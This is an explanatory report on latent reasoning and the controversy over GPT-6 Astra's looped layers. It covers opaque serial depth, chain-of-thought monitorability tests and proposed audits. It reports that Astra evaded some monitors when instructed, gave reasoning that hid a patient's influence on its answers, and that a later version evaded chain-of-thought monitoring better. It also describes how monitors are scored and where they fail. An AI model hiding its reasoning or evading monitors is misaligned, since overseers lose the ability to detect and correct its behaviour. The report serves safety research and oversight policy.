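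The readable vectors come from models that learned from human text. Gurnee and colleagues found J-space in a model that had been trained only to predict text, before it learned to act as an assistant. They suggest that words have a special role inside language models because a model's output is always words, and a format close to the vocabulary needs little translation. In a forum experiment, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, decoders trained on CODI's vectors worked less well than decoders trained on vectors from ordinary text. This fits the idea, since it suggests that CODI's vectors remain similar to those for text.

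Another forum post, *latent reasoning models might be a good thing*, argues that such vectors might even be easier to interpret than a written chain of thought, because each one holds a whole thought in a single position. That may be true of Coconut and CODI, which learned by imitating short written solutions. But as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, this training may be why those models' vectors are readable, and the same tools might fail on a model that learned to reason in vectors during pretraining.

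Gurnee and colleagues' explanation also gives some reason to expect drift. They predict that a language model that can generate images could develop a visual part of its workspace, because the internal format adapts to what the model has to produce. If a model spent thousands of steps producing vectors only for its own use, nothing would directly require most of those vectors to resemble words.

Training an oracle for such a model would be hard too. LatentQA depends on questions with known answers, and nobody knows the correct description of a thought that was never in words. A blogger at iter.ca who tried to train an oracle on CODI's vectors says that finding suitable training data is the hardest part.

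Researchers could measure drift by training a model to reason in vectors for longer and longer stretches and repeating the test with changed numbers at each stage. If the model stayed accurate while fewer of its steps passed the test, either it would be solving problems in a less familiar way or the logit lens would be becoming less able to decode its vectors. Trying the J-lens and an autoencoder on the same vectors would help to distinguish these two explanations.

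## GPT-6 Astra: the dispute over whether a leading model uses neuralese

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, would reveal less of its "thinking" than earlier ones. An unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development told the publication that the model used recurrent depth, which means running some layers more than once before writing each token.

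OpenAI's statements since then suggest that Astra used a limited amount of looping. No public evidence shows that it reasons at length in vectors, as Agent-3 does in AI 2027. But Astra's written reasoning reveals much less about its behavior than its predecessor's did, and people disagree about how much of this is due to its design.

### The report and OpenAI's reply

Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just led Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and he said the investigation would have suffered greatly without the agents' chains of thought, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Kahn (2026),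 *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the same day that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. He called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

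The reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, had called the news very bad if true. Afterward he thought the increase in hidden computation was probably minor, though he asked companies to go no further.

| Question | What is public | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra loop its layers? | Reported and not denied | An unnamed source, and OpenAI researchers' remarks that the looping was limited |
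| How deep is its computation? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4 | Pachocki's statement, with no published outside check |
| How many layers does it have, and how often do they run? | Unknown | |
| Does it pass vectors from one token to the next? | Unknown | Pachocki's figure would rule out long chains of this kind if he counted them |

The remarks Kahn reports about limited looping nearly confirm the story. Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture, but when Sheffield and colleagues discussed Astra's design in November, they still had only press reports and Pachocki's statement to go on.

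### What a factor of two would mean

Astral Codex Ten explains the reply by counting layers. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, but the blog guesses that the model had 120 layers. If that is right, Astra would run at most 240 layers for each token, whether it loops through the same layers or has more of them.

Suppose a task takes 120,000 layers of computation, each depending on the one before. A 120-layer model needs at least 1,000 passes through its layers, and it writes a token on each pass. A 240-layer model needs at least 500. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems. A model that fed its vectors back from one pass to the next could do the whole task without writing anything.

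Astral Codex Ten argues that looped layers are no worse for safety than the same number of ordinary layers. Companies have added layers for years without protest, and another company could have built a 180-layer model without outsiders knowing.

The equivalence holds for depth, but it makes the change look more routine than it was. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models had barely grown in recent years, so even a doubling would amount to years of ordinary growth. They also think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. For example, if GPT-4 had 120 layers and the model before Astra had 80, a 240-layer Astra would fit Pachocki's description and be three times as deep as its predecessor.

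### Opaque serial depth as a measure

Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps between readable points, gives the dispute a more exact unit than layers. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the text, and each logarithm is rounded up.

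A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 (2¹³) numbers and a text of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens has a depth of 8,600 steps, because each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100 steps. Running every layer twice doubles the depth to 17,200, and feeding back 1,000 vectors before writing a word raises it from 8,600 to about 8.6 million.

Published figures for real designs depend heavily on the method and on what counts as interpretable:

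| Design | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | By hand |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11,268 | Automatic |
| Test model with a mixture of experts | 4,096 | Automatic |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | Automatic |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate steps are interpretable | 23,571 | Automatic |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | Automatic |

The first three figures come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose automatic calculator takes seconds but overestimates the depth of Gemma 3 models by about 28%. They suggest that a mixture of experts lowers depth. But their test model had only 28 layers and they measured it on a 512-token text, so the comparison with Gemma doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

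The last three figures come from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text all at once and revises it over many steps. It is about 1.1 times as deep as the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times as deep if they can't. A company that reports a depth therefore also has to specify where it broke the computation into readable stretches, which Pachocki did not do in his short reply.

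Sheffield and colleagues used their own definition of depth and found no open model with a written chain of thought deeper than 17,000 steps. They would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that depth. Their definition has known faults, including that it gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long sequences of very small calculations, which they don't consider a real concern.

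Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow computations can't solve some problems that longer ones can, including certain kinds of planning. A model with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning between one written token and the next.

But depth measures only how long a hidden chain of steps could be. Developers can train a model to do several steps in one pass through its layers instead of writing them out. The model then writes less, but its depth stays the same, as Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge. Pachocki's figure could therefore be correct even if Astra's reasoning had become much harder to monitor.

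### What the tests of Astra found

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer report on the model's safety, called the decrease substantial.

To measure it, OpenAI had Astra perform a task and then asked a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra had done. For example, the researchers might add a hint to a problem and ask whether the hint had influenced the answer. OpenAI gave the monitor the chain of thought, the actions, or both. The monitor's score multiplies how often it detects the behavior when it is present by how often it correctly reports that the behavior is absent. A monitor that is right in 80% of the cases with the behavior and 90% of the cases without it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

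Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, often leaving out the evidence the monitor needed and sometimes writing nothing. When Astra wrote as much as Sol, much of the gap closed, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

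Monitors given only actions did somewhat better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint or opinion that had influenced them. But monitors given everything generally did worse with Astra, so this gain did not make up for its chain of thought being less useful to monitors.

Astra was also better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers this undesirable because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead a monitor. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, Astra evaded some monitors more often than Sol did, but monitors that also saw its actions caught most kinds of sabotage.

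OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. In one test, Astra had to work secretly on math problems that required long reasoning while it did a programming task. A monitor that saw the full record and was looking for unrelated math always noticed. This is good evidence about problems that require long reasoning, but weaker evidence about misbehavior that needs little reasoning or that a model could plan partly through harmless-looking notes.

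### How much Astra can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a competition math problem Astra could solve without written reasoning. It measured difficulty by how long a problem would take a person, and looked for the difficulty at which the model had a 50% success rate. According to the system card, the result was 30.9 minutes for Astra, nearly nine times the 3.6 minutes for Sol.

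AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If Astra's training data included some of the problems or their solutions, the model could have remembered answers rather than worked them out. AISI also had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice. The figure is therefore weak evidence of exactly how large the increase was. OpenAI's own tests support the finding that there was an increase. In them, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer.

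AISI also read Astra's reasoning and could generally follow it, though it found the style more compressed than Sol's and more of the phrases unclear. Astra's reasoning had therefore not turned into a private code, and its brevity hindered monitoring more than its vocabulary did.

### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI's researchers mainly attribute the decline to greater ability. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, said it resulted from the models' higher intelligence, not from changes to the architecture. A more capable model can do more in a single pass, so it needs to write less. This fits Astra's shorter reasoning, and OpenAI found that control over the chain of thought rose along with the ability to work without one.

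But the correlation can't rule out the architecture as an explanation, because extra loops should also improve a model's ability to work without writing.

Training may have contributed too. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during training on rewards, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, but indirect pressure is harder to rule out. Pachocki has pointed out that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Habits learned in those messages could carry over to the reasoning.

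The growth during training counts against looping as the only cause, since a model's design normally stays the same during that stage. Looping could still contribute, because training could teach a model to make better use of its loops.

Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. In the system card's denial, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not particularly explain Astra's control over its chain of thought. That statement does not cover the model's greater ability to work without a chain of thought, so Korbak's broader statement is the main denial.

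The benefits of looping are also probably too small to explain everything. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that running a block of layers twice helps a model predict text about as much as making the block 1.4 times as large. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI model for a comparison, and its guess was that doubling the layers by looping gives about an eighth of the gain from adding that many new layers. Neither figure measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

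A controlled experiment would help. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing a new method's effect on ability without written reasoning to its effect on overall ability. If every 10-point rise in overall ability in past models came with a 5-point rise without written reasoning, and a looped model gained 10 points overall and 9 without written reasoning, the extra 4 points would suggest that looping specifically favored hidden reasoning. OpenAI could run this comparison on small models with and without loops, but outsiders can't run it on Astra.

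### A false label or a bad precedent

OpenAI insists that Astra is not a neuralese model. It is probably right under the definition in AI 2027, where agents pass vectors from one step of reasoning to the next, because Astra reportedly loops only within a token. Astra would also fall far short of the 10,000 sequential operations that *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* requires, since a 240-layer model does about 1,200. If "neuralese" meant any thinking that a model does without writing, the word would apply to both Astra and GPT-4.

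The label matters because other companies might feel free to adopt neuralese if they wrongly believed that OpenAI had. Pachocki gave this as his reason for replying, writing that he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

Many critics care less about Astra's own reasoning than about what it could lead to. Several experts told Kahn that OpenAI's decision could make looping normal and lead other companies to take it further. Kokotajlo made the same point in his reply to Pachocki. The researchers Hashim described oppose any exception to the norm, even a little looping. Looping is also commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

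Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why developers might stop at a few loops. Each loop uses computation that the model could use to write more tokens, so at some point another loop helps less than more writing. Developers also lack examples of long reasoning in vectors to train on. Both are limits of current methods that better training could remove. Astra is therefore a weak example of hidden reasoning, but it does test whether companies will stop at a small amount.

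### Audits and limits

The argument over Astra took place mostly on social media, among people who didn't know how the model worked. Nine days after the news broke, Redwood Research published its proposal for giving outsiders better information:

- Companies would report the opaque serial depth of all their models near the frontier, including internal prototypes. They could express it as a multiple of the depth of an open model, which would avoid a baseline as uncertain as GPT-4.
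- Outside experts would check the figures. They would not need to see the design if they could interview employees and if employees could report problems to them.
- These experts would also review evidence about monitorability regularly, for example every six months, and run tests of their own.
- Each company would publish a policy on which designs it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

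Depth alone would be a poor basis for a limit, because it wouldn't have revealed most of what OpenAI's tests found. A commenter in the forum thread *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that test scores will overestimate safety if nobody also considers the architecture, and asks whether a shared commitment could cover both. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, had already called the harm to monitoring "a significant con of latent reasoning architectures". It advised developers to use monitorability scores as one consideration among many when choosing a design.

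In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI did not explain how it would define the limit.

Outside checks that rely on employees also require employees to feel able to speak. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all raised concerns about monitorability. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports both sides' accounts. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang wrote that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting. OpenAI maintained that the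 three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The public record doesn't show which account is right, but Understanding AI argues that remaining employees have reason to be wary either way.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release, and studies what affects it. It also described new safety reviews that a model must pass at each stage, and cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model OpenAI had held back.

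OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, although monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Outsiders can't judge whether this further decline came close to OpenAI's limit unless the company publishes it.
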